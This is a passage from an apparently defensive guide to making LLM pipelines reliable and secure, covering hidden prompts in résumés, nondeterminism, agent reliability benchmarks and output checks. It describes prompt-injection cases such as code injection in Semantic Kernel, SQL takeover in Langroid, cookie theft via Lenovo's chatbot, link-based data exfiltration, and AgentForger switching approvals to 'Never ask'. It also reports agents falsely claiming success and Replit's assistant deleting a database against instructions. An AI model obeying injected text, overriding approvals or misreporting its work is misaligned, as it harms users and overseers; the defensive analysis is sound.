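The pipeline can also extract facts before judging them. One model call would fill in a record for each requirement:

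```
{"requirement": "experience in the parts trade",
 "from": 2019, "to": 2025,
 "quote": "Parts clerk, Hamburg, 2019 to 2025"}
```

Code checks that the quotation appears in the visible text and that both years appear in the quotation, then calculates the six years itself. There is no field for a sentence calling the applicant outstanding. But invented experience passes every check, so in pipelines of this kind making up experience works better than inserting instructions to the model. The manager still has to ask shortlisted candidates for references or certificates.

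Fixing the criteria and their weights before opening the first application prevents text in a résumé from adding a new criterion. Fixed criteria also make decisions easier to explain, but they show applicants which keywords to add and can undervalue someone with an unusual career. CIJMG, a centre that advises judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, recommends a stricter limit in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It tells judges to use AI for summarising, extraction and structured research, but never to weigh evidence or decide the merits of a case.

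A second model can check the first, as the Minas Gerais centre also suggests, but the benefit is limited because an attack that works on one model may also work on the other. Scoring the file twice, once from the stored text and once from the visible page, is more informative. Barach's benchmark counts an attack as successful if it raises the score by more than 10 points out of 100 over the clean version, and the supplier could flag files with a similar gap between the two scores. This check detects hidden text that changes the result, but it misses anything that appears in both versions.

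The centre's sample prompt tells the model to report any hidden instruction it finds and whether it obeyed, but a model that has just followed a hidden instruction can't be relied on to report that accurately. The prompt also tells the model to draft a maximum fine for the party responsible. That seems rash, because even Auer, an experienced reviewer, at first blamed the wrong people.

Comparing the distribution of scores with earlier rounds takes almost no effort. If two applicants in 400 normally get full marks and this time ten do, someone should look at those ten before the shortlist goes out. One manipulated file won't noticeably change the distribution, and an attacker can avoid attention by asking for 88 points instead of 100. A change in the job advertisement or the model can also shift the scores.

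The remaining option is to check a sample of rejected files by hand. Suppose the model wrongly rejected 10 good applicants among the 380. A random sample of 30 rejected files has about a 56% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has about an 83% chance. Finding none in a sample of 30 is therefore weak reassurance for one vacancy. If the supplier uses the same pipeline for every vacancy, it can combine the samples, and after a few rounds of hiring it will have a much better estimate of how often the model rejects good applicants. The reviewer should mark the files without seeing the model's scores, since people tend to agree with a score they have seen.

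## Errors that need no attacker

A good applicant can be rejected even if nobody cheated, because language models also misread honest text. In the mailbox example, honest customers send nearly all of the 10,000 monthly messages, so even a low error rate regularly produces wrong outcomes.

### How ordinary failures show

| Failure | Example in the mailbox | How the supplier could notice |
|---|---|---|
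| Invented fact | The model returns an order number that isn't in the message | The number matches no order, or someone else's |
| Wrong extraction | The model returns Ms Brandt's March order | Someone compares the result with the message |
| Dropped content | A customer reports a torn gasket and asks about sealant, and the question disappears | The customer writes again |
| Broken format | The model returns a sentence instead of two fields | The code rejects it |
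| Different answers to the same input | One message gets "damaged" on one run and "technical" on the next | Someone runs the message twice |
| Changed behaviour after a model update | The share of "technical" messages doubles overnight | Someone compares the weekly counts |

Badly formatted output does the least harm because the code can detect it and try again. The other failures can all produce errors that go unnoticed. Complaints are a poor way to count these errors, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, but one who gets a refund that wasn't due probably won't.

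The redesigned pipeline can still make errors that its checks don't catch. Suppose a customer has two recent orders, a gasket set for €38.90 and a filter for €12.50, and reports a torn gasket. If the model returns the filter's order number, every check passes because the sender's address matches and the date is within 30 days. The code then refunds €12.50, which is €26.40 too little.

Agents make such errors too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Software checked the state of the database afterwards instead of relying on the agent's account. On average across the models, 10.3% of failed runs failed mainly because the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, such as editing the wrong record. Some of these agents reported success. In about 80% of failed runs, the main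 problem was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked.

### Why the same message can get different answers

Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering a setting called temperature. But the same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the answer should not vary.

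The cause is rounding. A model computes its probabilities through an enormous number of additions, and computers store each result with limited precision. This makes the order of the additions matter. If a computer kept only three digits, for instance, it would get two different answers to the same sum:

```
(1230 + 4) + 4:   1234 rounds to 1230, then 1234 rounds to 1230
1230 + (4 + 4):   1238 rounds to 1240
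```

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the same prompt can get different answers mainly because batch sizes vary, rather than because the parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up its additions, which changes how the results are rounded. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can neither see nor control. Usually the rounding makes no difference to the answer. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

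Thinking Machines asked a large open model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

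Companies that run their own models can make this change, but customers of a hosted service depend on the provider to make it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change answers noticeably. The effect is strongest in models that write out their reasoning first, because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

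For the supplier, this mostly affects borderline messages. A clear report of a torn gasket will probably get the same category every time, but one that mentions both a tear and a fitting problem might not, so two customers with the same complaint could get different treatment. Even a perfectly repeatable model could misread Ms Brandt's message the same way every time.

### When the provider changes the model

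A newer model can be better overall and still do worse at a particular job. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs, compared with 65.4% for the older GPT-5.4. On the insurance tasks, their success rates were 46.6% and 62.7%, respectively. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, up from 32.1% for Opus 4.6.

All the models received the same prompts, so different wording might have narrowed some of these gaps. But a company that switches models without changing its prompts is in the same position. Its developers have usually tuned those prompts to the old model, and the new one may interpret the same words differently. For example, the old model might have put "the box was crushed but the parts are fine" under "delivery", while the new one puts it under "damaged". Both categories are valid, so the code would raise no error and would start paying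 refunds for crushed boxes.

### How errors add up, and what voting can do

The first version of the pipeline gave the model four jobs. Suppose the model gets each job right 98% of the time if the earlier ones were right, and that errors are independent:

```
all four jobs right:          0.98^4 = 0.9224
messages with some error:     10,000 × (1 - 0.9224) = 776
```

Whether the jobs fail independently makes less difference here than one might expect. If each of the four jobs fails on 2% of 10,000 messages, the number of messages with at least one error ranges from 200, if all the jobs fail on the same messages, to 800, if no message has two errors. The actual number is probably in between, because a long and muddled message is difficult for every job.

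The redesign uses the model only for the category and the order number. Under the original assumptions, this would reduce the number of messages containing an error from 776 to 396 a month.

All errors count equally in these totals. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A clumsy sentence in a reply matters much less than a refund on the wrong order, so the supplier should estimate how much harm each kind of error does as well as how often it happens.

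An obvious remedy is to run the model three times and take the majority answer. For this, independence matters a great deal. Take a pipeline that gets 8% of messages wrong, and assume that two wrong runs always agree with each other:

```
exactly two runs wrong:   3 × 0.08^2 × 0.92 = 1.77%
all three runs wrong:     0.08^3            = 0.05%
majority wrong:                               1.8%
```

That is a large improvement for three times the price. But if the model misreads the same 8% of messages on every run, the majority is also wrong on 8%. Suppose instead that 4% of messages mislead the model every time and it makes random errors on about 4% of the others. The error rate for a single run is still about 8%, and voting reduces it only to about 4.5%.

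Voting can even increase errors on hard messages. If the model reads a message correctly 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Ms Brandt's message could be one of these, since whatever makes the model choose her March order on one run will probably do so on the next.

Disagreement between the runs is often more useful than the vote. If three runs label a message "damaged", "delivery" and "technical", the supplier knows the message is ambiguous and can pass it to a clerk. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may make the same mistake every time. Voting works only for short answers that code can compare, since three drafts of a letter will nearly always differ.

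### Success on every run

Most benchmarks report how often a model completes a task in a single run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, the agent must follow a written company policy, and software compares the final database with the correct one.

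To estimate pass^k for one task, researchers run the task several times and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, four of the ten possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%.

Later benchmarks use the same measure. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results on τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also use tools, and *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests agents on 20 software-repair tasks. The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent.

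| Benchmark | Model | One run | All runs | If equal and independent | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% of 8 | 2% | Yao and colleagues |
| τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% of 3 | 73% | *GRADUS* |
| τ²-bench | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% of 3 | 64% | *GRADUS* |
| Business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% of 20 | 0.03% | Li and colleagues |
| Fault repair | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 33% of 5 | 7% | *Incident-Arena* |
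| Fault repair | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 27% of 5 | 5% | *Incident-Arena* |

("25% of 8" means that pass^8 was 25%.)

GPT-4o's result is now only of historical interest, but much newer models still have a gap between how often they succeed in a single run and how often they succeed in every run. The gap is much smaller than it would be if runs were independent, because failures, like successful injections, are concentrated in certain tasks. Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the business tasks in all 20 runs. On the rest, it succeeded about 36% of the time on average.

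This limits how much repeated runs can help. In 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, completed only 11% of the business tasks every time but 89% at least once. It failed the remaining 54 tasks in every run, so voting among those runs could not have corrected them. Because failures are concentrated in certain tasks, a company can sometimes identify the kinds of request that fail and choose not to automate them.

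These rates don't transfer directly to the mailbox, because the agents held long conversations and chose among dozens of tools, while the supplier's model fills in two fields. The *Incident-Arena* results are also imprecise because they come from so few tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's single-run rate is 43% to 74%.

Errors in the benchmark may cause some consistent failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Rabanser's team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on these tasks and on 165 tasks for general assistants. They ran each task five times, repeated the tests with reworded instructions, and deliberately made tools fail.

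Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but the researchers' overall reliability score improved only slightly. The score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to how a request was worded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in customer service.

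The reliability score deliberately leaves out how often the agent is right. For a task with success rate p, part of the score is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore gets a lower consistency score, even though its owner would probably prefer the change. The finding that models still vary between runs is more useful than the small change in the overall score. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only one agent design per benchmark and used a language model to judge rule violations.

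### Long tasks and damaged documents

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, an organisation that measures AI models' abilities, tracks this with a 50% time horizon. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes it as the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, where length means the time a person would need.

METR estimates that the task length Claude Mythos Preview can handle is at least 16 hours at 50% success but only 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%. Reducing failures from one in two to one in five therefore means giving the model tasks at most about a fifth as long. The gap could be larger, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An owner who needs 98% success would have to choose tasks much shorter than three hours.

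Editing the same file repeatedly is a long task that can look like a series of short ones. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and program code. It paired each edit with another that reversed it, so a perfect model would reproduce the original. For instance, a model split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merged them back into one ledger in date order. Software compared the contents rather than exact wording, so writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g didn't count as damage, but changing 200 g to 800 g did.

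After 20 edits, the three best models at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or damaged 25% of the content on average. Across all 19 models, the average was about 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly.

About 80% of the damage came from a few bad steps rather than a gradual buildup. In each of these steps, a pair of edits lowered the document's score by at least 10 points out of 100. A user who checked the first few edits could easily have found nothing wrong and stopped checking. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best ones mainly altered it, and an altered figure is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

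Scores after a few edits poorly predicted scores after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Scores also fell more on larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

Four of the models did about six points worse on average when they had tools for reading and writing files and running code. Laban and colleagues tested only a basic set of tools, so better-designed ones might have helped.

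Newer models probably do better too. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, tested in a version 16 months newer, kept 71.5%. Few companies would let a model rewrite a file 20 times without keeping the original, but a pipeline that updates a price list every week would reach 20 edits in under five months. The supplier can avoid most of this risk by having the model return only an item number and a new price. Code then changes that one line, so the model never rewrites the other prices.

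### When the next step trusts a false statement

When a model fills in an order number field, it returns only a value such as "48213", even when the number is a guess. The next step treats the number as a fact because the code can't distinguish a guess from a confirmed order number. A clerk could tell a colleague that the message is "probably about the September order", and the colleague would know to check.

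This is why OWASP moved misinformation up its 2026 list. Invicti explains that the 2025 entry dealt mainly with people trusting fluent answers too much. Models now also call tools, authorise actions and direct other agents, and in such a chain, OWASP writes, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". For example, an assistant that reports bugs could invent one, and a second agent that fixes every reported bug might then change working code.

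Rabanser and colleagues list several failures in real products. Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. The chatbot case is the closest to OWASP's concern, though a business owner would have had to act on the advice, which a pipeline would do automatically.

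The owner may have to pay for such mistakes. A 2024 American Bar Association article reports that a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies are liable for information their chatbots provide. The supplier's standard letters reduce this risk, but if the system picks the wrong category, a customer can still get the wrong letter.

### Remedies and their limits

Removing a model step also removes its errors. The supplier could do this for the order number, because ordinary code can search a message for five-digit numbers and compare them with the sender's orders:

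```
numbers = every five-digit number in the message
orders  = the sender's orders that have one of these numbers

if there is exactly one such order:
       use it
else:
       pass to a clerk
```

The model would then return only the category. If it is right 98% of the time, about 200 messages a month would get the wrong category, compared with 396 that had some error when the model filled in both fields. The code would find both of Ms Brandt's orders and send her message to a clerk. A five-digit postcode would matter only if it matched one of the customer's own order numbers.

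But this code can also make silent errors. If Ms Brandt had written only that her new gasket was torn, "unlike the one in order 41877", the code would have found exactly one order and used the wrong one. Her message would again reach a clerk because of the March delivery date, but with a more recent order the pipeline could refund the wrong item. A model might have interpreted that sentence correctly. The supplier can test both methods on its old mail to see which makes fewer mistakes, or use both and send a message to a clerk when they disagree.

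The prompt should allow "unclear" as a category. A model that has to choose between "damaged", "delivery" and "technical" will choose one even if the message is only a photograph and a question mark. Clerks will need some time to read the messages marked "unclear", and if the model used that label too readily, say for 20% of messages, they would have 2,000 more to read each month.

Allowing the answer also doesn't ensure that the model will give it when it should. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents doing multi-stage analysis know when to continue, take another route or stop. On one of these three types of decision, 11 of the 13 agents didn't get a single task right in all three attempts.

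The model's own confidence ratings have a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than older models' did. But on the general-assistant tasks, it had become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence for every message, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but the supplier can't use it to decide which messages to check.

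Checks against records catch many invented facts. Code can confirm that an order exists, belongs to the sender and contains a gasket, but not that the gasket is torn. Records can also be wrong, and a delivery date that a courier entered late would pass every check.

Asking a second model to check a document for changes is a weak substitute for keeping records. Laban and colleagues compared two versions of a document using GPT-5.4 as a judge and other general measures of similarity. All of these missed many changes that specially written software detected, and none explained more than 25% of the variation in the software's scores.

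Finally, the fixed model version in the supplier's inventory keeps an update from suddenly changing the pipeline's behavior, though answers may still vary a little with the provider's hardware and load. The supplier can choose when to change versions, but it will have to eventually because providers retire old ones, and until it does, it misses improvements such as Opus 5's much better resistance to injection.

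## Checks between the model's output and the action

In the redesigned mailbox example, ordinary code acts on the model's answer. That code should treat every value in the answer as if an attacker controlled it, as Microsoft (2026) advises for tool calls. The right check depends on where the value goes next, because text that is harmless in a letter can be a command to a database or browser.

### What a schema check proves

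A schema lists the fields an answer must have and the values each field may hold. The supplier's schema allows a category from a short list and an order number of five digits. Suppose the model reads Ms Brandt's message about the torn gasket and returns her March order:

```
{"category": "damaged", "order_number": "41877"}
```

| Question | How the supplier finds out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer have the right form? | Code compares it with the schema | Yes |
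| May this sender ask about this order? | Code compares the sender's verified address with the order record | Yes |
| Is this the order she means? | Someone reads the message | No |

The schema check tests only the form of the model's output. It is still worth having, because a field limited to five digits cannot hold a command. A field that accepts any text gives much less protection.

Model output can match its schema and still carry an attack, as Microsoft's researchers showed with Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source library for building agents. They built a hotel finder in which the model turned a request such as "Find hotels in Paris" into a search with the city "Paris". The library pasted the city into a line of Python code that filtered the list of hotels, then ran that line. An injected prompt could make the model return a "city" that was still text, as the schema required,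 but that ended the quotation early and continued with the attacker's code.

The library's developers had foreseen this, so their code rejected any filter that contained a name from a list of dangerous functions, and it ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed. The researchers reached equally dangerous functions through names missing from the list, and a single prompt started a program on the machine that hosted the agent. The flaw affected agents that used one kind of document store with its default filter. The repaired version permits a short list of harmless operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and rejects most others. A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones because its author doesn't have to think of every attack.

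### Database queries and web pages

The supplier's order lookup is a fixed SQL command with a gap for the order number, so the database never runs anything the model wrote. Some products let the model write the whole query instead. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), an entry in the flaw catalogue of Spain's cybersecurity institute, the library Langroid ran such queries directly. If the database account had the right to start programs, an attacker could take over the database's host machine. The attacker could do this without talking to the agent, by placing hostile text in data the agent read.

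Debian's *CVE-2026-25879* adds that the repaired version accepts only SELECT commands, which read data, and blocks known dangerous patterns within them. *CVE-2026-33324 Detail*, in the US government's NVD catalogue, describes a similar flaw in SQLBot, which ran SQL from the model's answer without validating it. HackerNoon also reports an injection flaw in AnythingLLM's SQL agent that the developers repaired in March 2026.

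Allowing only SELECT commands prevents changes, but a SELECT command can still read every customer's address, so the database account needs narrow permissions whatever the code checks. In Langroid's case, an account that wasn't allowed to start programs would have blocked the takeover. For a regular question such as "Who has ordered nothing since June?", a developer can write the query once and let the model supply only the date. The placeholders in such a query can hold values but not table or column names, so code has to pick those names from a fixed list. Queries for questions that nobody foresaw need to run on a read-only copy of the data without customers' names or addresses.

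On a web page, the danger comes from HTML tags, which a browser interprets as formatting or as programs to run. Escaping replaces the characters that mark a tag with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters:

```
from the model:   Ring <b>torn</b>
after escaping:   Ring &lt;b&gt;torn&lt;/b&gt;
```

Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, lacked an effective check of this kind in 2025. Researchers at the news site Cybernews sent it a 400-character message. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the message began with an ordinary question about a laptop and then asked for the answer in HTML and other formats. When someone opened the conversation, code in the answer ran and captured their session cookie, the data a website uses to recognize a browser that has already logged in. The researchers, quoted in the AI Incident Database, said the attack also captured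 the cookies of human support staff once the chat passed to them. *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) explains that an attacker could then enter the support system without a password and read live chats.

The supplier's clerks face the same risk if they read customers' messages and the model's drafts in a browser. Their ticket screen has to escape both, even though customers never open it.

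### Links and images

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both sent data out in a web address that software fetched without the user clicking on it. PromptArmor points out that chat programs such as Slack and Telegram also fetch links to show previews, so data can leave as soon as an agent posts its answer. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, relays a simple remedy, which is that an application posting to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages.

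A list of trusted sites gives only partial protection, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Many reputable sites have addresses that forward the visitor elsewhere, so a request can pass the check and still reach an attacker's server. OpenAI instead lets its agents automatically fetch only exact addresses that a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found on the public web. For any other address, the agent looks for a different source or the user gets a warning.

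This rule stops an agent from adding private data to an address, but not from leaking data by choosing which known addresses to visit, as ZombieAgent did. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would slow such a leak but not stop it. It also warns that every developer at OpenAI must know about the rule and apply it.

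The supplier has an easier job because it needs so few links. When the drafting model wants to point a customer to a manual, it can return a name from a list:

```
{"manual": "gasket-fitting"}
```

Code then inserts the address stored under that name and removes every other link and image from the draft. Any program that fetches content should refuse redirects to sites that aren't on the list.

This cleaning should happen before the output reaches any screen, including the ones only developers use. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows why, using a mock banking tool that checks customers' identities. Poisoned text from the web made the model write an image address containing a customer's passport and financial details. The tool blocked the answer and marked it for review. When a developer opened the blocked answer in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the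 attacker.

PromptArmor reported this in November 2025, and the company that screens reports for OpenAI closed the case as not applicable. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published it, and in January 2026 said a fix was under way. A pipeline's owner can avoid depending on such fixes by reading suspicious outputs as plain text in a viewer that loads no external content.

### Code that a model wrote

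If a pipeline has to run code from a model, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and no access to the rest of the machine. The sandbox should hold no passwords or keys, have no network connection unless the task requires one, and stop after a fixed time. Deleting the sandbox after each job prevents one customer's data or malicious file from affecting the next job.

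The functions that move files into and out of a sandbox need as much care as the sandbox's isolation. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel could run Python in a cloud sandbox, and a helper function copied files from it to the host computer. A developer had accidentally marked this helper as a tool that the model could call, and it accepted any destination. An injected prompt could therefore have the model create a program in the sandbox and copy it into the Windows folder whose contents run at the next sign-in, all without breaking the sandbox's isolation. Another helper could have copied the host's login keys into the sandbox. Microsoft removed the download helper from the model's tools and added a check that files go only to permitted folders.

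In the mailbox example, the supplier runs no model-written code and has little reason to start. If it later wants a monthly analysis of complaints, it can run such code in a sandbox, on a copy of the data with names removed, and let only a small table of numbers out.

### Payments and model bills

The code for refunds already takes the amount from the order record and pays once per order, up to €50. But "once" is harder to guarantee than it looks. If Ms Brandt sends her message twice and two copies of the program handle them at the same moment, both may find no earlier refund and both may pay. The program has to reserve the refund before it pays:

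```
in one indivisible database step:
       if the order has a refund entry: stop
       else: add an entry marked "pending"

pay order.price, with the order number as the reference
mark the entry "paid"
```

The reference helps when the connection fails halfway and the program can't tell whether the money went out. Many payment providers recognise a repeated reference and refuse to pay again, so the program can safely retry. Without one, an ordinary network fault could cost the supplier as much as a fraud.

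The pipeline also spends money on the model. Providers charge by the token, and a sender can raise the bill by making the model read or write far more than its task requires. Girvin (2026), in *Token Torching*, claims to have invented that name for the attack. IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat* lists three methods described by the security company Bitsight:

- contradictory instructions that the model tries to reconcile
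- puzzles or needless extra tasks hidden in the material it reads
- requests worded to produce long or repetitive answers

Bitsight hadn't seen a confirmed case of the attack when IT Brew wrote about it in July 2026. Its researcher Emma Stevens found 275 results on hidden parts of the internet in which people discussed the attack or claimed to have done it, but no proof. Accidents are probably a more common cause of runaway bills. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security notes in ReversingLabs that an agent may keep retrying a failed step, and that the result is the same whether an attacker or a bug started the loop.

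Stevens recommends limiting the number of requests per user. Invicti reports that OWASP, in its 2026 entry on unbounded consumption, no longer considers this sufficient, because one request can be very expensive when a model reasons at length or calls a chain of tools. OWASP recommends limits on tokens and spending, as well as circuit breakers, which stop an agent that continues without making progress. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a circuit breaker in its automatic mode that makes it go back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

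Suppose an ordinary message to the supplier uses 1,500 tokens. At about 330 messages a day, the pipeline uses some 500,000 tokens daily, so these caps would leave honest customers plenty of room:

| Cap | Limit | When the pipeline reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | 10,000 tokens, including retries | The message goes to a clerk |
| Per sender | 20 messages a day | Further messages go to a clerk |
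| Per day | 2 million tokens | Model calls stop, and a developer gets an alert |

One sender can then use at most 200,000 tokens a day. An attacker can easily get ten addresses, which together could still exhaust the daily allowance and leave everyone else's mail waiting. With the caps, such an attack causes a delay instead of an unlimited bill, and the supplier can shorten the delay by blocking the addresses responsible.

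Caps in the pipeline's code do nothing against someone who steals the model key and uses it elsewhere. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes key thefts that ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone noticed, and says victims are very unlikely to get the money back. The supplier should also set a hard spending limit in its account with the provider, if the provider offers one, because an e-mail warning alone would let the charges continue until someone read it.

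### What a reviewer has to see

Some actions need a person's judgement because a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo, or because code can't check the fact that matters. In the mailbox example, these include refunds above €50 and messages that the model labels "unclear". A delivery letter with only fixed sentences doesn't need approval, and each unnecessary approval request makes the clerk a little less likely to read the next one.

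The screen should show the action that the code is about to carry out, with values taken from records:

```
Pay €84.00 to the card used for order 50127?

Customer's words:   "Two of the four seals arrived split."
Delivered:          3 September
Earlier refunds:    none on this order
Reason for review:  amount above €50

[Pay]   [Refuse]   [Open the full message]
```

A model's summary of the case would be a poor substitute, since a customer can influence it. OpenAI's safeguard applies the same principle to outgoing data. When it detects that an agent would send something from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation. Code also has to carry out exactly what the clerk approved. If the amount, recipient or letter changes afterwards, the program should request approval again.

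### AgentForger: approvals that a link could switch off

An approval step is useless if the text it is meant to guard against can turn it off. OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees build agents by describing them in ordinary language, and those agents can use the employee's mail, files and chat accounts. By default, the agents need approval before they change or send anything. Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for agents, found that a single link could build an agent that never asked for approval. Zenity disclosed the flaw on 23 July under the name AgentForger in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026).

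The link opened the real ChatGPT site and contained instructions for the agent builder. The page submitted them immediately instead of leaving them in the input box for the employee to read. The attack required the employee to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one account, such as Outlook. Because of that existing connection, no new consent request appeared.

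In Zenity Labs' test, the builder then did the following without another click:

1. It created an agent and attached the connected accounts.
2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
4. It started a "preview", which in fact acted on the victim's real accounts.

On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for new instructions from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the researchers had it map the organisation, find a database password in Slack, and send colleagues a Teams message in the victim's name with a link to a fake login page. They also tried a request to approve a $242,500 transfer.

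Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the part of the address that carried the instructions. The attack was a demonstration, and neither account mentions a victim. The fix closed the route through a link, but Zenity Labs also attributes the flaw to the builder letting the same prompt change security settings. Neither account mentions whether OpenAI changed that too.

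The supplier should therefore keep its list of actions that need approval in a configuration that no model can write to. Changing the list should require a developer's login and a colleague's agreement, like any other change to the refund code.

### How often people approve without looking

Even approvals that an attacker can't switch off may protect little if people click through them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention after many requests. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

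Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in a test environment. At some point, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

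Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% of testers missed the danger early in a session. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing it properly, may have contributed. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and people whose own work was at risk would probably check more carefully.

Anthropic published these figures while making the classifier the default in its product, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The results in its earlier post were less favourable, with the classifier missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In both posts, Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

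Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Many of these rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, but they suggest that people engage more with an occasional decision that has visible consequences than with a long series of small ones. Too many requests can also lead people to turn the check off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

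This is a reason for the supplier to give its clerks few reviews, in short batches, with a real question in each. The supplier can also occasionally add made-up cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the clerks catch, as long as the code can't pay these cases by accident.

### Confidence scores and what they can sort

A pipeline can use the model's confidence score to choose which messages people review. The score may be a number that the model writes in its answer or a probability computed from its tokens. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that nine out of ten answers with a score of 90% are correct.

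To check this, the supplier can run the first version of the pipeline on 1,000 old messages for which clerks have established the right result. Suppose it gets these figures:

| Confidence score | Messages | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 12 | 98% |
| 85% to just under 95% | 250 | 19 | 92% |
| Below 85% | 150 | 47 | 69% |

If most scores in the bottom group are around 80%, the model is overconfident there. Code can correct this by replacing each score with the share of messages in its group that the model got right. This makes the scores more accurate but doesn't move any more wrong messages into the group that clerks would review. The scores are useful for choosing what to review because the bottom 15% of messages contain 60% of the errors. Newer models may not be better at separating right outputs from wrong ones, as Rabanser and colleagues found on general-assistant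 tasks.

A score that is well calibrated on average may still be far too high for a small group, such as messages in Polish, so the supplier should check important groups separately. A new product or model version can also make the old figures obsolete. The score measures how likely the model is to have read the message correctly, not whether the customer's claim is true, so a message can score 99% as a report of a torn gasket when the gasket is whole.

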